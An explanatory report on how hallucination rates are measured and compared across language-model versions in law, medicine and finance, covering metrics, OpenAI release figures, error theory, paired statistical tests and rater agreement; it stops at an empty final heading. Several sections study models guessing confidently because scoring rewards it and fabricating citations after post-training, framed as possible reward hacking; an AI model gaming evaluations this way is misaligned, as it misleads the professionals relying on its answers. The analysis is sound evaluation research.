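# Measuring hallucination rates across model versions in law, medicine and finance

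## What a hallucination rate counts and what changes between model versions

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes write fluent but false text, which researchers call hallucinations. These errors matter most to people who must act on an answer and take responsibility for it, such as a doctor choosing a dose or a lawyer signing a brief. Developers often announce a lower hallucination rate when they release a new model.

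On May 5, 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5.3 Instant, with GPT-5.5 Instant. According to OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the new model produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than the old one in internal tests on deliberately difficult, high-stakes prompts in areas like medicine, law and finance. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, the drop was 37.3%.

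The 52.5% figure alone is of little use to a hospital or law firm. It would need to know what OpenAI counted as a hallucinated claim, what the initial rate was, and which numbers OpenAI divided to get the percentage. It would also need to know whether its staff now use the same model that OpenAI tested.

### Kinds of error

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source the model relies on. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, give an example from banking in which a model states that the Bank of Canada's policy rate is 4.25% when the latest central bank data show 5.00%. The statement looks plausible, and the figure may have been correct earlier.

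Some hallucinations are fabrications, in which the model invents something that does not exist. The best-known kind is a court case that no court ever decided. In misgrounding, the model cites a real source for a claim the source does not support. For example, a legal memo might cite a real appeals court decision for a rule the court never adopted. Misgrounding is harder to detect because a lawyer has to read the decision to find the error, whereas searching for an invented case is enough to expose it.

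An omission leaves out something the task required, such as a penicillin allergy missing from a hospital discharge summary. Most evaluators count omissions separately from hallucinations, but *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) includes cases where a model misrepresents a document by leaving out crucial details. Two careful evaluators could therefore score the same discharge summary differently. An abstention is a refusal to answer or a statement that the answer is unknown, for instance when a user asks for a profit margin that the company has never published.

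A correct answer can contain errors. Pesaranghader and Li describe a model that correctly advises against approving a mortgage but cites an income-to-loan threshold of 0.7 when the right one is 0.6. Marking only the final decision would count this answer as a success, while checking every claim would reveal the wrong threshold. A customer who asked the bank for its reasons would also find the error.

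### False statements and unsupported statements

The definition of hallucination covers statements that are false about the world and statements that lack support in a document the user supplied. A statement can have one of these faults without the other. Researchers use "factuality" to mean accuracy about the world and "faithfulness" to mean support from the document.

Errors often contradict both the source and the facts. In Cossio's example, a model summarizes an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary says the agency rejected it. Alansari and Luqman (2025) point out in their survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination*, that unsupported additions can be accurate. For example, a model drafting a clinic note from a recorded visit might add that the patient has type 2 diabetes when nobody mentioned it. The patient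 may well have diabetes, but nothing in the recording supports the statement. A statement can also match its source and still be false, as when a model faithfully copies a misprinted revenue figure from an annual report.

Evaluators need different tests for factual errors and for departures from a source document. In a closed-book test, the model answers from what it learned in training, without search or documents, and the evaluator checks the answer against real-world facts. In a grounded test, the model must base its answer on documents it is given, and the evaluator checks the answer against them. A good result on one test is weak evidence of a good result on the other. OpenAI's 52.5% figure concerns factual errors, so a firm that mainly wants contracts summarized would need results from a grounded test.

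### The formulas

Four quantities turn up again and again in claims about new models.

| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Claim-level rate | false claims ÷ all claims checked |
| Response-level rate | responses with at least one error ÷ all responses |
| Guessing rate | wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + abstentions) |
| Relative reduction | (old rate − new rate) ÷ old rate |

Some evaluators count only major errors at the response level. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes the guessing rate under the name "hallucination rate", which most readers would take to mean something else.

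The claim-level and response-level rates can change by different amounts between versions because answers differ in length. Suppose 5% of a model's claims are false and each answer contains ten claims. If errors are independent, the chance that an answer contains at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Now suppose a new version cuts the claim-level rate by 23%, to 3.85%, but makes 13 claims per answer. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9615¹³, which is still about 40%. Real errors tend to cluster, so the formula won't match real figures exactly, but longer answers still raise the chance of at least one error.

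Something close to this happened with GPT-5.5, a model for complex professional work that OpenAI released in April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests of the model, reports results on conversations that users had flagged for errors. Individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. The 23% figure is ambiguous. Taken literally, it is possible only if at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, since 1.23 times anything higher exceeds 100%. If OpenAI meant 23% fewer false claims, that limit doesn't apply.

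With the GPT-5 models of August 2025, by contrast, the error rate per response fell more than the rate per claim. In a chart titled *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, OpenAI compared gpt-5-main with GPT-4o. False claims fell from 12.9% to 9.6% of all claims, a relative reduction of 26%. Responses with at least one major false claim fell from 20.6% to 11.6%, a relative reduction of 44%. The newer model also made fewer correct claims per response, 5.9 against 6.8, so part of the response-level gain may reflect shorter answers.

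A relative reduction doesn't show the error rate before or after the change. A 52.5% reduction could mean that the share of false claims fell from 40% to 19%, or from 2% to 0.95%. After the reduction, 1,000 claims would still include 190 false ones in the first case and about ten in the second. OpenAI announced the reduction without giving either rate.

The phrase "fewer hallucinated claims" could also refer to either a count or a rate. A model that writes less will make fewer false claims even if it is no more accurate, and OpenAI advertised GPT-5.5 Instant as giving tighter answers. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the measure as a percentage of claims, so the 52.5% is presumably a fall in the claim-level rate, which adjusts for length. The card also reports that GPT-5.5 Instant wrote slightly longer answers than its predecessor on a set of health conversations, so brevity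 probably doesn't explain the improvement, at least in medicine.

### One hundred questions, three verdicts

Abstentions make comparisons harder still. In an invented test of 100 questions, the old version of a model gets 40 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 30. The new version gets 60 right and 36 wrong, and abstains on 4.

| | Old version | New version | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 30 of 100 (30%) | 36 of 100 (36%) | up 20% |
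| Guessing rate | 30 of 60 (50%) | 36 of 40 (90%) | up 80% |
| Wrong answers, out of questions attempted | 30 of 70 (43%) | 36 of 96 (37.5%) | down 12.5% |

A developer and a critic could describe the same results differently, and both be accurate. The developer could report that the share of the new version's answers that are wrong is 12.5% smaller. The critic could report that the new version gives 20% more wrong answers in total, or that when it lacks the right answer, it now guesses nine times out of ten instead of five.

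Which of these matters depends on how the answers are used. Someone deciding how far to trust an answer needs the share of attempted answers that are wrong, which has improved. Someone responsible for everything that leaves the office needs the total number of wrong answers, which has risen by six. The new version abstains 26 fewer times, and gives 20 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones. If an abstention does neither good nor harm, the change is worthwhile as long as a wrong answer does less than about 3.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good (20 ÷ 6). That is surely the case for a trivia app, but it may well not be for drug doses.

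These rates don't show which questions the new version gets wrong, so they can't be used to count newly introduced errors, which are errors on questions the old version got right. The new version's 36 wrong answers could include no newly introduced errors, if the old version missed or skipped all 36 questions, or as many as 36, if it got them all right. To count them, an evaluator has to compare the two versions question by question. The rates also don't show the error profile, which is how a model's errors divide by type, severity and ease of detection. For example, 36 slightly outdated figures and 36 invented court cases produce the same rate.

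### What a version is

A model version is a particular release of a model together with its settings, so several parts can change between an old version and a new one.

The most obvious change between model versions is in the weights, the numbers that training produces. Another is in the default reasoning effort, the amount of computation a model spends working through a problem before it answers. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), a running record of changes for software developers, lists the default as medium for GPT-5, none for GPT-5.1 and medium again for GPT-5.5. A company that moved its software from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 using the default setting changed the weights and turned off reasoning at once. If its error rate then rose or fell, the company could not tell which change was responsible.

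Web search also affects how much hallucination rates fall between versions. *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), published when OpenAI released that model in March 2026, reports that hallucination rates on high-stakes questions fell by 26.8% compared with prior models with web search and by 19.7% without it. The gap was wider on conversations that users had flagged, where rates fell by 22.5% with search and 9.6% without. A firm that blocks web access for confidentiality reasons can expect reductions nearer the lower figures. The May announcement doesn't split its 52.5% figure this way. OpenAI also described GPT-5.5 Instant as better at deciding when to search, so the two models may search different amounts.

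A product's operator also places standing instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of the user's question. A legal research tool whose system prompt restricts answers to a firm's own files will make different mistakes from the same model in ChatGPT. Personal context has a similar effect. GPT-5.5 Instant can draw on a user's past chats, files and connected Gmail account, so two doctors who type the same question may give the model very different material.

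A new model under an old name is the hardest change to notice. Software developers could access GPT-5.5 Instant under the name chat-latest, which points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI released chat-latest on May 5, 2026, and updated the model behind it on May 28, June 24, August 6 and October 7. OpenAI offers snapshots of many models, which are fixed copies that keep behavior consistent, but its documentation page for chat-latest lists no dated snapshot. A clinic that tested chat-latest in early May would have had no way to keep using that model.

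These updates can be substantial. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in August, lists GPT-5.5 Instant as three separate entries: the original, a May update and a June update. On difficult prompts involving gore, 60% of the original's responses stayed within OpenAI's rules, compared with 83% for the June update. This test measures compliance with content rules, not accuracy, but the change is large for seven weeks under one name. The August card also covers a GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT that differs from the GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, so for a while the same name referred to two different models.

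Even within ChatGPT, the model can depend on a person's subscription and how much they have used it that week. According to *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page from the rollout of GPT-6 in late 2026, existing "Latest" selections move to GPT-6 automatically, while users on the free plan get GPT-5.6 Luna. When paying users reach a limit on extended reasoning, ChatGPT may continue with another available model. A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded their handling of images, and recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations. This would apply to an accountant who gives a model scanned statements.

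All this affects the baseline of a comparison as much as the new model. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026) gives results for the version OpenAI shipped on February 26. The May card compares GPT-5.5 Instant with the latest version of GPT-5.3 Instant, which was probably different. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, GPT-5.3 Instant's answers averaged 2,140 characters in the March card and 1,724 in the May card. OpenAI had revised its implementation of the test in between, but that is unlikely to explain the difference, because the answers of the older GPT-5.2 Instant barely changed in length (2,101 characters and then 2,145). Since the two comparisons probably used different versions of GPT-5.3 Instant, it would be a mistake to combine the March reduction of 26.8% with the May reduction of 52.5% to get the total improvement since the start of the year.

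## Why a newer model may guess more often

A newer model usually answers more questions correctly than its predecessor, but it can also hallucinate more often. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its new o3 model did both on one test, hallucinating about twice as often as the older o1. Two theoretical papers help explain how this can happen. The first, by Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, concerns facts that are rare in a model's training data. The second, by Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues, also considers how developers score tests.

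### Facts that appear only once

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant that follows instructions.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a base model will get some facts wrong even if its training data contain no errors. The proof covers arbitrary facts, which a model cannot work out from any rule or pattern if it never saw them in training. One of the paper's examples is that a person named Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday.

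The proof also requires the model to be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. Similarly, statements that a calibrated language model generates with a given probability appear in real text with that same probability, on average.

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 reports of people's lunches, and 500 of them appear exactly once. By an estimate that Alan Turing devised, about half of any further lunch reports would be ones missing from the data. To match real text, a calibrated model must therefore make at least about half of its lunch reports new ones. It can't tell which new reports are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of these will be false. This puts a floor of about 50% under its hallucination rate for lunches. In full, the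 bound that holds with at least 99% probability is:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible false ones) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny if the training set is large and there are enough possible falsehoods.

Kalai and Vempala assume that every training document is true and contains at most one such fact, that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging world, and that nobody prompts the model. Real conditions are messier, which would tend to raise the error rate. They also assume that unseen statements are roughly equally likely to be true and roughly equally likely to appear in text. This assumption matters more, because real facts often follow patterns that a model can learn, such as a person eating the same lunch every day. *Innovation* (2026), a later theory paper, points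 out that unless unseen statements are about equally likely to appear in text, the bound becomes uninformative once the training set is large enough relative to the pool of possible statements.

The floor doesn't explain invented citations, the errors that have embarrassed lawyers most. Kalai and Vempala note that a published article usually appears in many places, such as indexes and its authors' web pages, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. They suggest other causes, such as a model's limited capacity to store its training data. The same reasoning should apply to a court decision that later decisions cite. A newer model could therefore invent far fewer references, as GPT-4 did in a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder. The study found that 55% of GPT-3.5's academic references were fabricated, compared with 18% of GPT-4's (cited in Naboulsi, 2026, *Are Fake Citations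 a Form of Reward Hacking?*).

The floor applies to closed-book questions about obscure details, such as a figure that appears only in one small company's filing. For those questions, a larger base model has the same floor as a smaller one trained on the same text. The floor does not apply to arithmetic, which follows rules, or to grounded tests, where a checker can compare each statement with the document.

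### Generating and classifying

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to other kinds of error by comparing two tasks: writing a true statement and recognizing one. They imagine a classification test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. Any base model can take this test. It labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above a cutoff, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. A model that classifies badly must either give too much probability to errors or too little to valid statements, and in a calibrated model both lead to false output. The result is:

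error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − miscalibration

The factor of 2 arises because valid statements and errors each make up half of the classification test. A question about someone's birthday has two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 possible errors, so the middle term is only about 0.5 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model that misclassifies 10% of birthday statements will therefore give a false answer at least 19.5% of the time. The 2023 bound was too loose to give a useful minimum for birthdays, because it would subtract 300 ÷ 364, or 82 percentage points.

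This link helps predict which errors a new version will fix. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. A better model can fix such errors, but reasoning cannot recover a birthday that was missing from the training data. A third kind of error comes from falsehoods in the training text. Base models may repeat these, and post-training can partly correct them.

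Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A system that looked up answers in a database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would also be badly calibrated as a predictor of text, which is why pretraining doesn't produce it. Post-training could make a model behave more like this system, and in the second half of their paper they ask why it hasn't fully done so.

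### Why scoring rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under this rule a model should always guess, since even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its rubric an abstention might still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. If developers tune models to do well on such tests, they will favor versions that guess.

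Post-training can further encourage a model to guess. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people whose ratings steer this training often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. Automated graders, language models that score other models' answers, tend to give longer responses higher scores and often miss subtle errors.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is:

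p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

With t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point. If a model has 70% confidence in its answer, the expected score for answering is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, so it should answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the expected score at the same confidence is 0.7 − 2.7 = −2 points, so the model should abstain. Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring has t = 0.

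The choice of threshold can change which version scores higher. In the invented 100-question test above, the new version scores 24 points to the old version's 10 when t = 0.5, but −264 to the old version's −230 when t = 0.9. The two versions tie at a threshold of about 0.77, where the penalty for a wrong answer is about 3.3 points, the same break-even ratio as before.

Kalai and colleagues want the penalties added to the main benchmarks, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little effect while many other tests reward guessing. They also argue that an unstated penalty forces a trade-off, whereas a model can adjust to a threshold that is stated. They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, but consider this impractical because the harm varies too much between uses. Their scheme treats all errors alike, so a wrong filing date would lose as many points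 as a wrong drug dose.

### What happened with o3

OpenAI tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini on PersonQA, a set of questions about publicly available facts about people, and published the results in a system card on April 16, 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI doesn't say exactly how it calculated the hallucination rate. On SimpleQA, another test in the card, each model's accuracy and hallucination rate add up to between 91% and 100%, which suggests that both are shares of all questions. If the same is true of PersonQA, and the remaining responses were abstentions, the other figures in this table can be calculated from the first two rows.

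| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Abstentions | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Wrong answers, out of questions attempted | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Guessing rate | 30% | 80% | 75% |
| Points per 100 questions, t = 0 | 47 | 59 | 36 |
| Points per 100 questions, t = 0.5 | 31 | 26 | −12 |
| Points per 100 questions, t = 0.9 | −97 | −238 | −396 |

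OpenAI said at the time that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which produced more accurate claims and more hallucinated ones, but that more research was needed to understand the cause. The table supports this explanation. Per 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. Its attempts were also less accurate on average, as one would expect if it had started answering questions that o1 had skipped because it was likely to get them wrong. o3 ranks first under right-or-wrong scoring but falls behind o1 under even the mild penalty at t = 0.5.

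The result for o4-mini is different because it gave fewer right answers than o1 as well as more wrong ones. OpenAI attributed this to the model's size, saying that smaller models have less knowledge of the world and tend to hallucinate more. Less knowledge explains the lower accuracy, but it does not necessarily explain the extra wrong answers, because a model can abstain when it lacks the answer. Five months later, OpenAI wrote that it may be easier for a small model to recognize its limits, giving the example of a model that knows no Māori and can simply say so.

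These figures fit the theory but can't confirm it, since OpenAI didn't test whether scoring caused the extra guesses. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) also doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines, noting that PersonQA was an internal test and that OpenAI appeared to have shared no further details of it.

The trend reversed with a later model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post accompanying the September paper, compares o4-mini with the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. The newer model abstained on 52% of questions, compared with 1% for o4-mini. It answered 26% of all questions wrongly, down from 75%, and 22% correctly, down from 24%. A leaderboard that counted only right answers would therefore have ranked it lower, even though it made about two-thirds fewer errors. More than half of the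 answers it gave were still wrong.

### Objections and tests

Some researchers think that hallucination can't be eliminated. Cossio summarizes a proof by Xu and colleagues that any computable model errs infinitely often on some set of questions and correct answers. Xu and colleagues construct this set by choosing, for each question, a correct answer that differs from the model's. Their result doesn't really conflict with the abstaining database that Kalai and colleagues describe. Xu and colleagues allow only one correct output per question, so "I don't know" normally counts as an error, whereas Kalai and colleagues count it as valid. Neither result predicts how often a model will err on the questions that doctors or accountants ask.

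Search is a more practical challenge to the theory, because a model that can look up a rare fact doesn't need to have memorized it. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucinations, but reply that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to find a clear answer.

The theory is weakest in linking how tests are scored to how models behave. The mathematics shows what the best test-taker would do, but not that training produces one. OpenAI's own post says evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" and only set the wrong incentives. Kalai and colleagues also cite research in which post-training reduced some errors, such as repeating conspiracy theories.

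Naboulsi looked for the effect of incentives in citations by putting 900 questions about US federal case law, medicine and science to 12 openly available models (three model families, each at four stages of training). For works that exist but are rarely cited, the estimated share of responses with a fabricated or misgrounded citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after the last stage of post-training. Part of this rise occurred because the later versions cited more often. In one family, the base model cited something in 5% of its responses, compared with 76% for the final version.

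Changing only the prompt gave clearer evidence. When Naboulsi asked for at least two citations, the share of post-trained models' responses containing a false citation rose from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources had a much smaller effect. When the prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of responses with any citation fell from 68% with a neutral prompt to 32%.

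Before collecting the data, Naboulsi predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most for rarely cited works, where guessing should be most likely, but it rose about as steeply for well-known works. Naboulsi's answer to whether training rewards cause fake citations is "possibly, but not proven", because models that were only following the instruction to cite could behave the same way. Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training. The study also did not include closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

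## How two versions are compared: samples, expert raters and automated graders

A new version can score better than the old one without being more accurate, because of chance in a small sample, the choice of prompts or the way the answers were graded. Careful evaluators try to rule out these causes before attributing the higher score to the model.

### Matching results prompt by prompt

Suppose a hospital runs both versions on the same 500 prompts. The old version makes an error on 60 of them (12%) and the new version on 45 (9%). Because the prompts are the same, the hospital can also compare the two versions' errors prompt by prompt.

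| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 420 | 20 | 440 |
| Old version wrong | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Total | 455 | 45 | 500 |

The top row contains 20 errors that the new version introduced. They make up 44% of its errors, but the totals of 60 and 45 don't show them.

McNemar's test checks whether the fall from 60 to 45 could be luck. It ignores the 445 prompts on which both versions were right or both were wrong. If the versions were equally accurate, the other 55 should split about evenly between fixed errors and new ones. They split 35 to 20, which gives:

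(35 − 20)² ÷ (35 + 20) = 225 ÷ 55 = 4.09

This split has a p-value of about 0.04, meaning that two equally accurate versions would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time. Treating the results as two unrelated samples of 500 would give a p-value of about 0.12. Researchers usually take a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference, so the hospital's conclusion could depend on which method it used.

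Pairing, which compares the two versions prompt by prompt, detects smaller differences because some prompts are hard for both versions and pairing removes that source of variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls the gain in precision "free" and recommends pairing wherever practical.

The hospital's result is still borderline. A common variant of the test subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 196 ÷ 55 = 3.56 and a p-value of about 0.06. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), a comparison of 19 models, uses this variant. Someone who chose the formula after seeing the data could therefore decide whether the result counted as significant. A range is more informative than a p-value alone, and the paired results give a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 5.9 percentage points for the fall in the error rate.

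The same totals could also hide very different upgrades.

| Errors shared | Errors fixed | Errors newly introduced | Test statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 15 | 0 | 15.0 | 0.0001 |
| 25 | 35 | 20 | 4.09 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 60 | 45 | 2.14 | 0.14 |

In the first row, the hospital gains 15 correct answers and loses none. In the last row, all of the new version's errors are on questions the old version answered correctly, so what the staff learned about where the old version made mistakes no longer helps them.

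Outsiders can rarely tell which row they are in, because developers tend to publish only totals. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) compared nine models on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions, but had to use an unpaired test because it lacked results for each question. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. A paired test might have confirmed some of those three.

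A reader can sometimes use a published p-value to work out how many answers changed between two versions. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* tested GPT-4 on the same 191 multiple-choice questions for the UK medical licensing exam in June 2023 and December 2024. Correct answers rose from 168 to 179, with a p-value of 0.027. The exact form of McNemar's test gives that value if GPT-4 corrected 16 errors and introduced 5. When the answer options were removed, correct answers rose from 130 to 156, with a reported p-value of 1.00. That p-value is probably a mistake, because the test would give about 0.01 even if as many answers had switched between right and wrong as those totals allow.

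Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, published full paired results for one model, Qwen3-14B. They ran it on 213 prescriptions from a Chinese teaching hospital, with and without text from the drugs' package inserts in the prompt. These count as two versions here because the settings differed, although the weights were the same. The model hallucinated on 42 prescriptions without the inserts and on 10 with them. Nine prescriptions had hallucinations both times, 33 only without the inserts and one only with them, so the inserts helped and introduced almost no new errors.

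### How common newly introduced errors are

New releases of a model often do worse than this. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six updates to small open models, all of which raised average accuracy. They call a new error a "negative flip" and measure these flips as a share of the items the old version got right. For the hospital, that share would be 20 ÷ 440, or 4.5%. On one coding test, the old models solved between 121 and 296 problems, and in each of five updates the new version got 17 to 40 of those wrong. On a general knowledge test, Qwen2.5 answered a question about the loudest animal on Earth with the blue whale, and Qwen3 answered it with the howler monkey.

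If new errors appeared only where the old version had been unsure, staff could recheck just those answers. Sheng and Lu tested this by comparing the old version's confidence on questions that only it got right with its confidence on questions that both versions got right. On one multiple-choice test, the old version was less confident on a randomly chosen question from the first group than on one from the second 74% to 84% of the time, depending on the update. On a coding test, the range was 44% to 64%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

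*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) examined two updates on 2,000 multiple-choice questions in law, physics, psychology and economics, asking each question ten times. Accuracy rose from 44.9% with Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% with Qwen 3, but while 306 questions reliably improved, 254 reliably worsened, meaning that their success rates changed by more than random variation between runs would explain. In law, more questions worsened than improved, by about five to four, so a law firm that upgraded because of the overall score would have got a model that was weaker in law. These models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the ones behind ChatGPT, so the proportions may not carry over, but a net gain can hide losses in any model.

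### Repeated runs, clustered claims and zero errors

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so some apparent changes between versions are only variation between runs. In the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, Cacioli found 425 questions on which the success rate had reliably changed. A comparison using one run of each version missed 179 of them (42%). It also flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of those (25%) had not reliably changed. A hospital that listed its 20 newly introduced errors after a single run should therefore rerun those prompts on both versions before attributing the errors to the update.

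This variation matters most in small studies. *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease* tracked ChatGPT-4's answers to 51 questions over 180 days. The model got 47 right at first, 46 after 15 days and 50 at the end. Between the first two rounds, two right answers became wrong and one wrong answer became right. Three changed answers are too few to distinguish the effect of an update from ordinary variation.

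Asking each question several times and averaging the results makes a comparison more precise, with diminishing returns. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, two runs per question cut the variance of the score by a third compared with one run, and four cut it by half. No number of runs could cut it by more than two-thirds in this example, because the rest comes from which questions the test contains. Some evaluators instead turn down the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Miller advises against this because it changes the behavior being tested and can make the score less precise.

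Claims in the same answer also tend to be wrong together. If a model misreads a patient's diagnosis, for example, its advice on drugs, diet and follow-up may all be wrong. Suppose an evaluator checks ten claims in each of 500 answers and finds that 5% of the 5,000 claims are false. If the claims were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.6 percentage points. If the claims in each answer were always all true or all false, the evaluator would in effect have only 500 observations, and the margin would be 1.9 points. Real data fall somewhere between, and a clustered standard error accounts for how strongly the claims in an answer are correlated. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. A developer that reports tens of thousands of checked claims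 may therefore have much less evidence than it seems.

When a test finds no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent answers is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3 ÷ n, so 3 ÷ n is the upper limit at 95% confidence. If a version makes no errors in 500 answers, the limit is 0.6%. Showing that its error rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 answers without an error.

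*MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) asked 29 models for a biography of its author, a software researcher, and counted the false statements. GPT-5 made none, GPT-5.1 made two and GPT-5.2 made none. Each model wrote only one biography, so these counts don't show that accuracy fell and then recovered. The approximation 3 ÷ n doesn't work for a sample of one. After a single biography with no false statements, the exact upper limit on the error rate is 95%, so GPT-5 could still get something wrong in most of its attempts.

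### Expert raters

All these calculations depend on someone marking the answers correctly. Marking a legal memo or a discharge summary usually takes a lawyer or a doctor, who may still misjudge answers or favor one version.

Raters should not know which version wrote an answer, since someone who expects the new one to be better may judge it more leniently. Hiding the version's name may not be enough, because raters can learn to recognize a version that writes noticeably shorter answers. Evaluators should at least shuffle the answers and remove distinctive formatting. Liu and colleagues hid all of the experiment's results from the experts who decided which prescriptions were appropriate. Those experts later rechecked some disputed prescriptions without this blinding, which Liu and colleagues warn may have biased the second check.

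Before they start, raters also need a written rubric that defines an error. Liu and colleagues counted any assertion that contradicted the package insert or established clinical guidance as a hallucination. They applied this definition only to the problems the model explicitly reported, so they missed any hallucinations in its reasons for approving a prescription. They note that their rates are probably too low as a result.

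Grading errors by severity shows whether the dangerous ones fell along with the rest. Liu and colleagues list the lack of severity grading as a limitation, but they did sort errors by type. Invented drug interactions made up 16 of the 42 hallucinations without package inserts and 8 of the 10 with them. Interaction errors therefore halved, while all other errors fell from 26 to 2, so a pharmacist checking the version with inserts should spend a larger share of the time on interactions.

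Two raters should mark each answer independently, with a third settling their disagreements. The usual measure of how well the first two agree is Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance.

| | Second doctor flags | Second doctor passes |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor flags | 10 | 10 |
| First doctor passes | 10 | 170 |

They agree on 180 of 200, or 90%. But each flags only 10% of outputs, so they would often agree even if they flagged at random. They would both flag 1% of outputs (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass 81% (0.9 × 0.9), for 82% agreement. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that they covered:

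kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two pharmacists who judged hallucinations for Liu and colleagues had a kappa above 0.8. The doctors' kappa was 0.44 because both flagged only 10 of the 30 outputs that either of them flagged.

Kappa can look low when errors are rare, so some researchers also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For these two doctors, AC1 would be 0.88. A reader who sees only one of the two statistics could badly misjudge how reliable the ratings are. The four counts in the table are more useful than either statistic.

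Those counts also allow a rough estimate of how many errors both doctors missed. If every flag is correct and the doctors miss errors independently, each catches about half of all errors, since each flagged 10 of the 20 that the other found. There would then be about 40 errors in total, including 10 that neither doctor saw. A third doctor who reviewed only the disagreements would not see those 10. If subtle errors are harder for everyone to catch, both doctors would have missed more than 10.

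### Automated graders

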